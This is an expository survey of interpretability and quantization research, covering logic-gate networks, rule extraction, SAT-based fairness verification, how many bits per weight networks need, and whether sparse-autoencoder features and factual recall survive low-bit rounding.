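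3. Collect the states that the network visits and look for a pattern of bits or whole numbers in them.
4. Write the rule for updating the state as a table, and search for a short formula that reproduces it.

The search for a pattern is necessary because a network can store simple values in a messy form. Suppose its state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5, so subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives exactly 1, 2, 4 and 5. Rounding the original values directly gives 2, 3, 6 and 8, which loses the pattern.

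When the task was to add two binary numbers, the states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the current output digit and the carry. The extracted program reads both numbers from the last digit to the first. At each step, it outputs 1 if the two digits and the carry have an odd sum, and it sets the next carry to 1 if their sum is at least 2. To add 3 (011) and 6 (110), it first reads 1 and 0 and outputs 1. It then reads 1 and 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. Next it reads 0 and 1 with the carry, outputs 0 and carries 1 again. This last carry becomes the first digit of the answer, 1001, or 9. This is the standard method for adding binary numbers in hardware. Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that the extracted code adds any two binary numbers correctly.

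MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30, and it failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The benchmark included only tasks that an RNN had learned perfectly, so MIPS's failures come from the extraction, not the network. Some extractions failed because noise put a few wrong entries in the table. Others failed because the network used a continuous quantity, for instance to track which digit had appeared most often. The largest network had a state of only 81 numbers.

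### Networks built from gates

Other researchers train the gates directly. A gate with two inputs has four possible input combinations and outputs 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible gates. Training has to choose one of the 16 for every node, but it works by small adjustments and so can't jump between them. Researchers therefore start each node as a mixture. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) gives the formula as

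output = p_1 × f_1(a, b) + … + p_16 × f_16(a, b)

where a and b are the inputs, f_1 to f_16 are the gates, and the shares p_1 to p_16 are positive and add up to 1. The gates also need smooth versions that accept values between 0 and 1. As *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains, AND can become a × b. Similarly, OR can become a + b − ab, and XOR (exactly one input is on) can become a + b − 2ab.

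Suppose a node's inputs a and b are 0.9 and 0.8, and the node is 70% AND, 20% OR and 10% XOR. The gates give 0.72, 0.98 and 0.26, so the node's output is the weighted sum 0.504 + 0.196 + 0.026, or about 0.73. After training, each node keeps only the gate with the largest share, so this one becomes AND.

Some of these networks are easy to read. One that learned to make a grid of cells form a checkerboard needed only six gates, one of which was redundant. But *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) cites a circuit that classifies 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with just under 29 million gates, which is few compared with its competitors. Examining one gate per second without stopping would take about 11 months. Each gate is clear on its own, but the reader still has to work out what large groups of them do together.

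The wiring does little to make a logic gate network modular. In the usual design, each gate's two inputs are chosen at random before training, so the network learns what each gate does but not how the gates are connected. It can still cut a connection by choosing one of the 6 gate types, out of 16, that ignore at least one input. But the method doesn't reward it for forming separate modules.

Logic networks are also hard to train. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) notes that they soon stop improving, which limits how deep they can be, and uses an ordinary network as a teacher to raise their accuracy. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) extends the method to sequences and tests it on English-to-German translation, which is closer to the language models that Am8ryllis had in mind.

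Logical rules are easier to understand when the inputs are named quantities, such as a patient's age or test results, than when the inputs are pixels or internal activations. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) trained networks of AND, OR and NOT operations on tabular data, including medical and industrial examples, and obtained readable IF-THEN rules.

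### Proving things about a logic network

The strongest results so far use SAT solvers. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used one to check small networks for fairness. They wrote a logical formula that contains two copies of the network and describes a violation. For example, two people who differ only in ethnicity get different labels, and the network is more than 90% confident about one of them. If the solver proves that nothing satisfies the formula, no input can produce such a violation. Testing can't establish this unless it covers every possible pair of people.

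The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each and worked on five tabular datasets about people, such as credit and income records. For each network, the researchers searched for the lowest confidence level above which it was fair. The solver finished each search within eight hours, except for networks with more than 100 gates per layer on one dataset. For one of the largest networks and one of the smallest, each check took less than 10 seconds. Kresse and colleagues note that SAT solvers can also check ordinary networks with binary weights and activations.

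Am8ryllis was therefore right that logic makes exact checks possible, at least at this size. The largest network had about 900 gates, roughly 30,000 times fewer than the image classifier above, and Am8ryllis had warned that SAT solvers may struggle with millions of connections. A proof also covers only the property that someone specified. It can show that ethnicity never changes a network's answer, but not how the network reaches that answer.

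### Turning language models into rules

In later comments, Am8ryllis reported having built a small language model entirely from AND and NOT gates, and was still working on tools to simplify and analyse it. By then Am8ryllis was less sure that the logic form is easier to interpret, and described it as "differently difficult". Another commenter, Vaniver, argued that human language is complicated, so a network that models it well has to be complicated too, whatever its weights look like, and this limits how simple any readable version can be.

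In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained transformers, DistilGPT2 and BERT, to sort tweets into four emotions, then converted them to logic. Each token in the converted models carries yes-or-no statements, and rules made of AND, OR and NOT determine the statements for the next layer. The researchers replaced the last layer first and worked backwards, retraining the remaining neural layers each time to fit the logic above them. For attention, they tried choosing tokens in two ways, by comparing whole-number scores and by applying learned rules.

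| Test accuracy | DistilGPT2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Logic, attention by comparing scores | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| Logic, attention by learned rules | 57.4% | 63.7% |
| Simple classifier that only counts word pieces | 64.0% | 64.0% |

The version that also uses rules for attention is the closest to pure logic, but it did no better than counting word pieces. The version that compares scores did better, but it gave the same answer as DistilGPT2 on only 69.5% of the test tweets, compared with 65.3% for the word-piece classifier, which is a serious weakness in an explanation of the original network. Li and colleagues also retrained the lower layers during the conversion and fitted the circuit only to tweets that the original had classified correctly. The result is better understood as a new classifier that learned from the original than as a translation of it.

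The circuit is partly readable. For the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji, it correctly answers "sadness". One rule gives the emoji a particular label if, among other conditions, two attention heads select a token from a group that includes "cry", "miss" and pieces of "depression" and "anxiety". The rule also requires another head to select nothing from a certain group. In the last layer, a head finds the emoji by this label, which adds 127 votes for sadness and removes 57 from joy.

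The final answer depends on many such votes. At the last step, 73 statements are true, and sadness finishes 1,909 votes ahead of joy. The three strongest statements supply 471 votes of that lead, or about a quarter, so they explain only a small part of the decision.

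## How many bits of each weight does a network use?

A trained weight usually takes up 16 or 32 bits, but most networks need far fewer. One image classifier matched its usual accuracy with three trained bits per weight, and language models with billions of weights can be trained mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. Someone explaining a network still can't simply ignore the remaining bits. Dropping them from any one weight has a negligible effect on the result, but a unit in a large model sums thousands of weighted inputs, and the errors sometimes accumulate.

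### How small errors add up

Suppose a unit has 4,096 inputs, each 1 or −1 at random, and its weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, with an average of zero and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.03. The weighted inputs partly cancel when added, so the spread of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The square root of 4,096 is 64, so the sum has a spread of 64 × 0.03, or about 1.9.

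Rounding moves each weight by at most half a rounding step s. If the errors fall evenly within that range, their spread is s/√12.

| | 4 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding step s | 0.0143 | 0.00079 |
| Largest error from one weight | 0.0071 | 0.00039 |
| Spread of the total error, if errors are independent | 0.26 | 0.015 |
| Worst possible total error | 29 | 1.6 |
| Spread of the unit's total | 1.9 | 1.9 |

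If the rounding errors in the weights are independent, 8 bits are plenty, since the total error is under 1% of the signal. At 4 bits it is about 14%. In the worst case, every error has the largest possible size and pushes the total in the same direction. The total error is then 15 times the signal at 4 bits and nearly as large as the signal at 8 bits. For n inputs, the worst-case error is √(3n) times the typical error, or 17 times for 100 inputs and 111 times for 4,096, so the gap widens as networks grow.

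The figure of 29 also requires every weight to lie exactly halfway between two allowed values. In an ordinary layer the rounding errors average half the maximum, so the most damaging input, whose signs all match those of the errors, would change the total by about 15. A random input would essentially never change it that much, because 15 is about 55 standard deviations from zero.

### When errors do not cancel

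Errors stop cancelling when many weights are wrong in the same direction. Suppose all 4,096 inputs are 1 and every weight is 0.005, so the total is 20.5. The 4-bit grid rounds each weight to zero, so the total falls to zero, although each weight supplied less than 0.03% of it. The 8-bit grid rounds each weight to 0.0047, and the total falls by 1.1, or about 5%. Deleting the last digits instead of rounding always moves a weight towards zero, so every error lowers the total if the inputs have the same signs as their weights.

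One remedy is to round at random. On the 4-bit grid, 0.005 is 35% of a step, so a program can round it up to a full step 35% of the time and down to zero otherwise. The total then averages 20.5, with a spread of about 0.4. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) describe this in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* as the usual way to keep rounding errors from pushing the adjustments in one direction, since a small bias can build up over a long training run.

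In a real network, the effect of an error depends on its direction as well as its size. Bernstein, Di Carlo and Schwab (2026), in *Soft Quantization*, rounded the weights of an image classifier, ResNet-20, to 4 bits and compared it with copies to which they had added random noise of the same size in each layer. The rise in loss from rounding was within the range that the noise produced. They then retrained the network with a force that pulled weights with similar values together until they shared values, which left about 3.8 bits per weight. These weights had moved 50% farther from the originals than the rounded ones, yet the loss rose much less than it did with random noise of that size. Training can evidently find large changes that the network tolerates, whereas rounding doesn't take the loss into account.

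### Why worst cases make proofs long

The gap between typical and worst-case errors is a serious problem when proving things about a network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models average 99.9% accuracy. Running a model on all 17 million possible inputs proves its accuracy exactly but takes about 2^47 operations. The researchers looked for shorter proofs that rely on an explanation of how the model works. In this explanation, its single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to.

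| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's three paths separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what the paths do | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume the worst case for everything it doesn't explain. In these models, the matrix that decides how much attention each number receives has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that pattern causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several smaller matrices, and when the researchers simplified each of those separately, they had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, too large to guarantee anything useful.

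Gross and colleagues call such leftovers structureless. They cancel, but no pattern explains why, and confirming it requires multiplying out the matrices, which a short proof is meant to avoid. Rounding errors are the clearest example. At 4 bits, a proof that covers every possible input and every way the weights could round has to allow for an error of 29, although the actual error is almost always below 1.

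ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs are therefore too strict a standard for large networks. It proposes assuming that errors are unrelated until someone finds a pattern in them. Mathematicians do this informally when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. For the unit above, the method gives 0.26 instead of 29, but anyone who noticed that all the weights were 0.005 would have to revise the estimate. For the same small transformers, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees. However, such an estimate can't rule out a rare input on which the errors line up.

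### Three trained bits

In *Bit-wise Training of Neural Network Weights*, Ivan (2022) measured how many bits matter by training them individually. Each weight had a sign bit and up to 31 bits for its size, and Ivan chose which bits training could change. A ResNet classifying CIFAR-10 photographs matched the accuracy of the ordinary 32-bit version when training changed only the sign and the two most significant size bits, leaving the other 29 at their random initial values. Accuracy fell when training could change more than 17 bits, and it was three or four percentage points lower when training could change only the sign.

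Ivan then filled the 29 unused bits per weight with passages from *Hamlet* in one test, and with 29 other trained networks that each needed one bit per weight in another. Neither changed the accuracy noticeably, so more than 90% of the storage can hold arbitrary data.

This is a weaker reason than it sounds to ignore the low bits of a finished network. The random bits were set before training began, so training could adjust the other three bits to compensate for any errors they caused. Ivan also took two small networks trained in the ordinary way, converted their weights to whole numbers and overwrote the low bits. In these networks, only about the last six bits could take any value without significantly affecting accuracy.

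Training with fewer bits per weight also set more weights to exactly zero, which made networks sparser without a separate pruning step. Ivan's explanation is that a weight is zero only when all its size bits are zero, which hardly ever happens by chance when there are 31 of them.

### Bits of knowledge per weight

Another way to count is to measure how much information a network can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how many bits the facts contained. A birth month, for example, has 12 possible values, so it contains log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. A model that gives the right month a probability of 1 has stored all 3.6 bits, and one that gives it a probability of ½ has stored 2.6. Each person's facts contain about 48 bits, not counting the name.

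After seeing every fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, largely regardless of their size and shape. After 100 repetitions, they stored about 1 bit per weight. Rounding the finished 16-bit models to 8 bits barely reduced the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on strings of random symbols, which contain no patterns to learn and so can only be memorised. They used larger and larger training sets until the amount memorised stopped growing. On average the models held 3.51 bits per weight in 16-bit format and 3.83 in 32-bit format, so doubling the precision added only 9%. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same kind of measurement to another family of transformers, trained on random labels, and got about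 0.78 bits per weight, so the count depends on the experiment.

Weights can't safely be rounded to any of these numbers of bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per weight and still lost about two thirds of that when their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Even a little information can depend on a weight's later digits. For example, the answer to a yes-or-no question, which is one bit of information, might depend on which of two weights is larger. If the weights are 0.051 and 0.053, the 4-bit grid in the example above rounds both to 0.057 and erases that bit, while the 8-bit grid keeps them distinct.

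### Rounding afterwards or during training

Much of this loss comes from rounding a network that was never trained for it. The alternative is to round during training. The program keeps a precise copy of every weight, makes predictions with a rounded version, and applies the adjustments to the precise copy. If the rounding step is 0.0143 and a typical adjustment is 0.0001, it takes about 70 adjustments in the same direction to move a weight by half a step. Training therefore needs the low bits of the precise copy to accumulate small adjustments. The predictions never use these bits directly, so they can be discarded after training.

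Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, compared the two approaches using invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. The table gives the bits of knowledge per weight in models with about 25 million weights. The same model trained and stored at 16 bits held 1.72 bits per weight. Paudel and Sheshappanavar rounded finished models with GPTQ, as Allen-Zhu and Li did.

| Precision | Rounded after training | Trained with rounding | Trained with rounding, better schedule |
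|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

At 8 bits the choice hardly matters. At 4 bits, training with rounding preserves seven to nine times as much, and below that, rounding a finished model left nothing the researchers could measure. (Allen-Zhu and Li's models kept more at 4 bits, so the exact loss depends on the set-up.)

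The last column concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments to the weights. The standard schedule lowers it gradually over the whole run, while the better one holds it high and lowers it only in the last tenth. Under the standard schedule, the larger ternary models first stored a fair amount of information and then seemed to lose most of it because of the time they spent at intermediate learning rates. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the drop to the birth month, which the models never learned to predict. The scores for the twelve months kept growing until the models' predictions were extremely confident and usually wrong.

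The calculation adds up the losses on all six facts about a person, so one very bad guess can cancel out the knowledge measured for the other five. The models' other predictions stayed the same, and a different measure of memory showed no drop. Paudel and Sheshappanavar therefore leave open how much of the collapse is lost knowledge. The 4-bit results don't have this problem, because those models did not collapse. Even with the better schedule, ternary models held only about a quarter as much knowledge as 16-bit ones, which the researchers don't explain.

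### Large models trained in 4 bits

Four-bit training now works at the scale of real language models, with exceptions. It uses formats such as Nvidia's NVFP4, in which small blocks of 4-bit numbers share a scaling factor. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. Its training loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version, with a small gap late in training. The model scored about as well on most benchmarks.

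By October 2026, Agrusa and colleagues had combined the best parts of several recipes. They used up to a trillion tokens to train each of two models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for any token. The smaller model's final training loss was less than 1.2% above that of a 16-bit version, and the larger model's was less than 0.81% above.

Both models kept the last 15% of their layers at 16 bits. When the researchers put every layer of the smaller model in 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Their methods for reducing rounding error did not prevent this, so they suspect that some layers need values that 4 bits can't represent. Short tests would not have revealed the problem. They also gave the wrong ranking of recipes, because the weaker ones often looked better until well past 150 billion tokens.

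A loss within 1% is a good result, but it doesn't show how much such models remember. In the biography experiments, 4-bit training kept 58% to 71% of the 16-bit model's knowledge. The biography models were about 300 times smaller than the smaller of Agrusa and colleagues' two models, and the researchers had deliberately given them more facts than they could store.

### Fewer bits or fewer weights

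Precision scaling laws predict how well a model will do from its size, its training data and its number of bits. The starting point is an established formula for the loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) and later work treat low precision as if it removed some of the weights:

loss = A × (e × N)^−α + B × D^−β + E

Researchers fit the constants A, B, E, α and β to experiments. The share e depends on the number of bits and is close to 1 at high precision. If e is 0.9 at 4 bits, a 4-bit model with 100 million weights does as well as a 16-bit model with 90 million.

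The formula shows why fewer bits per weight can be a better use of memory. Suppose a model can take up 1.6 billion bits, and e is 1 at 16 bits, 0.9 at 4 bits and 0.2 at 1 bit (invented figures). The model could have 100 million weights at 16 bits, 400 million at 4 bits or 1.6 billion at 1 bit. Multiplying by e gives 100, 360 and 320 million effective weights, so 4 bits is the best choice.

*QuEST* (2025) fitted the formula to models with 30 to 800 million weights at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 16 bits, and found the best trade-off at around 4. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a version in which each added bit helps less than the one before. Paudel and Sheshappanavar note that one version of the formula predicts a share of about a quarter for ternary weights. This matches the share of knowledge their models kept, although the formula was fitted only to models with 3 to 16 bits per weight.

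*Scaling Laws for Precision* also found that models trained at lower precision generally lose less performance when their weights are rounded further after training. This fits the biography results, since a model trained with coarse weights can't have stored much in the fine digits.

The spacing of the allowed values matters too. On an evenly spaced grid, the maximum rounding error is the same for a weight of 0.1 as for one of 0.001. Floating-point formats space their values more closely near zero, so the error is roughly proportional to the weight. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that, for linear regression, errors of constant size reduce the model's effective size, while proportional errors do not. Both kinds reduce the effective amount of training data.

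### Bit counts as a measure of complexity

The number of bits a network needs can also indicate how complicated its solution is. According to the minimum description length principle, the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest message consisting of the model followed by the data encoded using the model. Extra bits in the weights lengthen the first part, so they improve the model by this measure only if they shorten the second part by more.

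Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extend this principle to neural networks with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same behaviour. If a network has d weights and its loss may rise by ε, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

bits per weight ≈ (λ / d) × log₂(1/ε)

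The learning coefficient λ describes how quickly the set of acceptable weights shrinks as the tolerance ε gets smaller. The volume of that set is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

Suppose a network has two weights between −1 and 1, its loss rises by w₁² + w₂² as they move away from zero, and the tolerance is 1/256. Then λ is 1, and the formula gives ½ × 8, or 4 bits per weight. This makes sense because each weight must stay within about 1/16 of its best value, and 16 intervals of width 1/8 cover the range. If the loss depends only on w₁, λ is ½ and the average falls to 2 bits, although w₁ still needs 4 bits and w₂ needs none. A low average may therefore mean that the network could do without many of its weights, not that all of them can be stored at low precision.

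Urdshals and colleagues tested the theory on the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights of copies saved at different points in training to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. They also estimated λ by letting random noise move the weights and measuring how much the loss rose. Over much of training, the number of values needed rose almost linearly with λ, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). Both rose during training, so the models became harder to compress as they learned.

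A rise of 0.5 nats is large, since it cuts the probability of the correct token by about 40% on average. The paper also describes the straight line sometimes in terms of bits and sometimes in terms of allowed values, but the line can't be exactly straight in both, because bits are the logarithm of the number of values. The experiment is good evidence that λ and compressibility are closely linked, but weaker evidence for the formula.

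ARC's bit count for explanations, which it applied to the small AlgZoo models, works in a similar way. The full total is the length of the explanation plus the surprise that remains once someone has it. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true". Without an explanation, each of the 256 input combinations adds one bit of surprise. Noting that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, lowers the total to about 107 bits. Pointing out that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. By this measure, the low bits of a weight add to the length of an explanation only if the explanation relies on them.

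### Stating the precision of an explanation

The number of bits an explanation has to cover depends on how closely it should match the network. Dmitry Vaintrob, an interpretability researcher, argues that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. A table of which word tends to follow each sequence of two or three words accounts for most of the improvement that training brings to a large language model. If training lowers the loss from 10.8 to 2.0 and the table alone reaches 4.0, for example, the table explains 77% of the improvement, but few people would say that it explains the model. An explanation that matched the network exactly would have to account for every accident of training, including the noise in each weight and every memorised example.

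Vaintrob proposes that researchers state the loss at which an explanation is meant to hold and test it on a weakened copy of the network with that loss. They would make the copy by using a mixture of training steps and noise to randomly sample weights that are near the originals and have the chosen loss. (Urdshals and colleagues used the same kind of procedure to estimate λ.) The copy should lose memorised details first and keep general methods, because a general method lowers the loss more for the precision it uses. Vaintrob suggests setting the scale by the gap between the network's loss and that of a much better model, but admits that loss may not be the best measure of precision. The proposal includes suggested experiments but no results.

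Rounding is a cruder way to weaken a network, because it disturbs general methods and memorised details alike. However, it puts a clear limit on what explaining the rounded copy can achieve. If a 4-bit copy's loss is 0.05 nats higher than the original's, even a perfect explanation of the copy leaves that much of the original's performance unexplained. That average increase could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from an extra 5 nats of loss on one token in a hundred.

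## Do a network's features and knowledge survive when low bits are dropped?

Rounding a network's weights may raise its average loss only slightly yet greatly change how it represents text, or make it forget facts that seldom come up. Researchers who looked for such changes in features, neurons and factual recall found little damage at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the results depend heavily on the rounding method and on what the researchers measure, and knowledge that earlier training had supposedly removed can come back.

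### Measuring feature survival

In June 2026, Duan tested whether the features that an SAE finds in a full-precision model are still there after rounding. The SAE stays the same throughout:

1. Run the 16-bit model on a text and use the SAE to turn one layer's activity into features.
2. Round the weights, then run the model on the same text with the same SAE.
3. For each feature, calculate the correlation between its activity in the two runs, token by token.

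A feature counts as surviving if the correlation is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. Duan used two language models, Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B, and considered only features active on more than one token in 1,000.

| Bits | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity |
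|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371.1% |

As low bits are dropped, features become less distinct before they disappear. At 6 bits, 49% of Gemma's features are degraded and none are damaged, whereas at 4 bits 55% are damaged.

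Perplexity is a poor indicator of this loss of features. Rounding Gemma to 7 bits improved its perplexity, but 18.7% of its features did not survive. The improvement appeared in all five text samples that Duan tried, and also when the model had more context for each prediction. With more context, even 6-bit rounding lowered perplexity by 3.5%, although only half of the features survived. Duan suggests that slight rounding may act as a mild regulariser, but did not establish this. The 16-bit model also predicted the text badly before any rounding. Its perplexity was 459 in the main test and 46 with more context, so it typically gave the right token a probability of about 0.2% and 2% respectively. A random change can more easily help a model that predicts this badly, so the improvement may not carry over to normal use.

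Survival rates depend on the cut-off, and even more on the layer. At 6 bits, 80% of Pythia's features survive with a cut-off of 0.8, and 44% with a cut-off of 0.95. The Pythia features in the table come from the fifth of the model's six layers. In the third layer, 99.95% of features survived 6-bit rounding and 95% survived 5-bit rounding. Rounding errors probably build up from one layer to the next, though the difference may also come from the two layers having different SAEs.

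### Weak features blur first

Duan could predict which features would fail at 6 bits from their behaviour in the original model. Given one feature that survived and one that did not, a simple formula with four statistics identified the survivor 92% of the time for Pythia and 97% for Gemma. The best single predictor was a feature's peak activation. In Gemma, 5% of the quarter of features with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest.

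The likely reason is that rounding adds noise, which drowns out weak signals. If the noise is independent of the feature,

correlation = 1 / √(1 + (noise / signal)²)

where the signal is the spread of the feature's original activity and the noise is the spread of the error. A feature three times as strong as the noise has a correlation of 0.95 and survives. One that is only as strong as the noise has a correlation of 0.71, and one half as strong has 0.45. Surviving takes a signal about twice as strong as the noise. Each bit removed roughly doubles the error in the weights, so the noise overtakes more and more features as precision falls. This is a simplification, since an SAE also sets weak readings to zero.

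Duan found that features that fire often were more likely to fail than features that fire rarely. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó had found the same pattern in pruned language models a few months earlier, in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), according to Duan. This may seem to conflict with a 2019 result on image classifiers. Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruned classifiers could keep nearly the same overall accuracy while getting worse on a small set of images, many of them unusual or hard to classify.

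But a rare feature is different from a rare example. A feature that fires on only one token in 900 may still fire strongly. Duan's count also leaves out every feature that fires on fewer than one token in 1,000, which is 83% of the Pythia SAE's features and 56% of the Gemma SAE's. A fact about a little-known person might come up once in a million tokens, so the count would leave out a feature for it. The experiment therefore can't show whether rare knowledge survives.

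### Pruning harms almost the same features

Duan also pruned both models by magnitude until their perplexity was about the same as after 6-bit rounding. This took a sparsity of only 17.5% for Pythia and about 16% for Gemma. Duan then divided the number of features that failed under both methods by the number that failed under either, which gave 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma. If the two methods had harmed features independently, these ratios would have been about 0.24 and 0.37.

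Pruning harmed 61% of Gemma's features and rounding harmed 49%, so the highest possible overlap is 0.487/0.614, or 0.79. The Gemma figure is close to that limit, which means pruning harmed nearly every feature that rounding harmed, along with some others.

Signal and noise can explain this too. Pruning and rounding both make small errors in many weights, and the total error degrades weak features whatever its source. Rounding also prunes some weights, and at 6 bits it sets to zero every weight smaller than 1/62 of the largest in its group.

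Borobia and colleagues found that Wanda, the main pruning method in the vision transformer study, preserved features better than magnitude pruning did. They also found that a feature's survival doesn't necessarily predict how much ablating it affects the model. The number of features a model loses therefore may not show how much the loss affects it.

### What a fixed SAE and simple rounding cannot show

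Using the same SAE for both models avoids differences that come only from training two SAEs. But a fixed SAE reads each feature along a fixed direction. If rounding turns a feature's direction by 30 degrees, the SAE picks up only 87% of its strength, mixed with activity from other features. The correlation may then fall even if the rounded model still uses the feature in the same way. The correlation can also miss real changes, since it would still be 1 if rounding halved a feature's activity on every token. Duan did not test whether changing a degraded feature still affects the model's behaviour as it did before rounding.

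The rounding was also the simplest kind, with no adjustment for the model's usual inputs. Common tools round more carefully, so the damage is probably smaller in the 4-bit models that people actually use.

### Studies that found little change

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, examined the neurons of several models with up to 7 billion weights and found no drastic change at 8 or 4 bits. They counted dead neurons, whose activity stays near zero across a whole dataset; salient neurons, which contribute heavily to a prediction; and redundant pairs of neurons, whose activities have a correlation above 0.8.

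| Measure | Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead neurons, first layer | OPT-6.7B | 23.35% | 23.45% | 23.43% |
| Salient neurons, three layers | Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Salient neurons, three layers | Qwen 2.5 7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Redundant pairs | Phi-2 | 907,352 | 748,867 | 781,583 |
| Redundant pairs | Llama-2-7B | 21,644 | 24,124 | 23,315 |

Their conclusion is reasonable for the totals, but some individual counts changed a lot. In the first layer of Mistral-7B, the number of salient neurons fell from 513 to 142 at 4 bits. More importantly, a total would stay the same if 100 salient neurons became unimportant and 100 others became salient, so it can't show whether the neurons are the same ones. Duan compared each feature with itself, which would detect such a swap.

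*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, a LessWrong post, tests whether the SAEs released for Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models still work after rounding. The share of the activity's variation that an SAE fails to rebuild was 0.35% at 16 bits and 0.38% at 4 bits for the model with 4 billion weights, and 0.42% and 0.44% for the one with 12 billion. Rounding changed the activity by 1.1 to 1.9 times the SAE's normal error, so the SAEs were handling a real change. The author notes that the test doesn't compare individual features.

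An SAE can rebuild the activity well even when some of its features have changed. Suppose it describes a token as feature A at 10 and feature B at 0.5, and rounding lowers B to 0.2. The SAE may rebuild the activity almost perfectly both before and after rounding because A accounts for nearly all of it, even though B has lost more than half its strength. Reconstruction quality depends mostly on the strong features, while Duan's method weights every feature equally.

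Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. The original SAEs worked almost as well on the pruned models as new SAEs trained on them. Reusing the original SAEs could save a lot of training, but this comparison too measures each SAE as a whole.

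The rounding methods also differ. Singh and Sajjad and the Gemma 3 post used the popular bitsandbytes library, whose 4-bit format places its allowed values closer together near zero, where most weights lie. At 4 bits, this raised the loss of the Gemma 3 models by 2.0% and 2.7%. Duan's simpler rounding raised Gemma-2-2B's loss by about 6% and Pythia-70M's by about 37%.

In *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) measured how much the rounding method matters by testing eight models on the same 22 tasks. The average score at 16 bits was 0.44. Rounding to 4 bits with one step size per row of each weight matrix, which is close to what Duan did, lowered it to 0.28. Using a separate step size for every 128 weights gave a score of 0.38, recovering almost two thirds of the loss for about 0.15 extra bits per weight. More sophisticated algorithms added only about 0.02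 to the score. At 8 bits, even the simplest rounding had almost no effect.

### Where rounding breaks the computation

Factual recall is a more direct test of knowledge than perplexity. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) rounded models' weights with GPTQ, a standard method that adjusts for the model's usual inputs, and tested the models on sentences such as "The capital of [country] is". At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 27% of the 7,777 facts it had recalled correctly at 16 bits. Three other models lost about 12% each.

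The 4-bit models partly retained these facts, since the right answer usually stayed among the model's top five candidates, behind a wrong one. At 2 bits, accuracy dropped to zero, and the Llama model mostly produced common tokens such as "the" and full stops.

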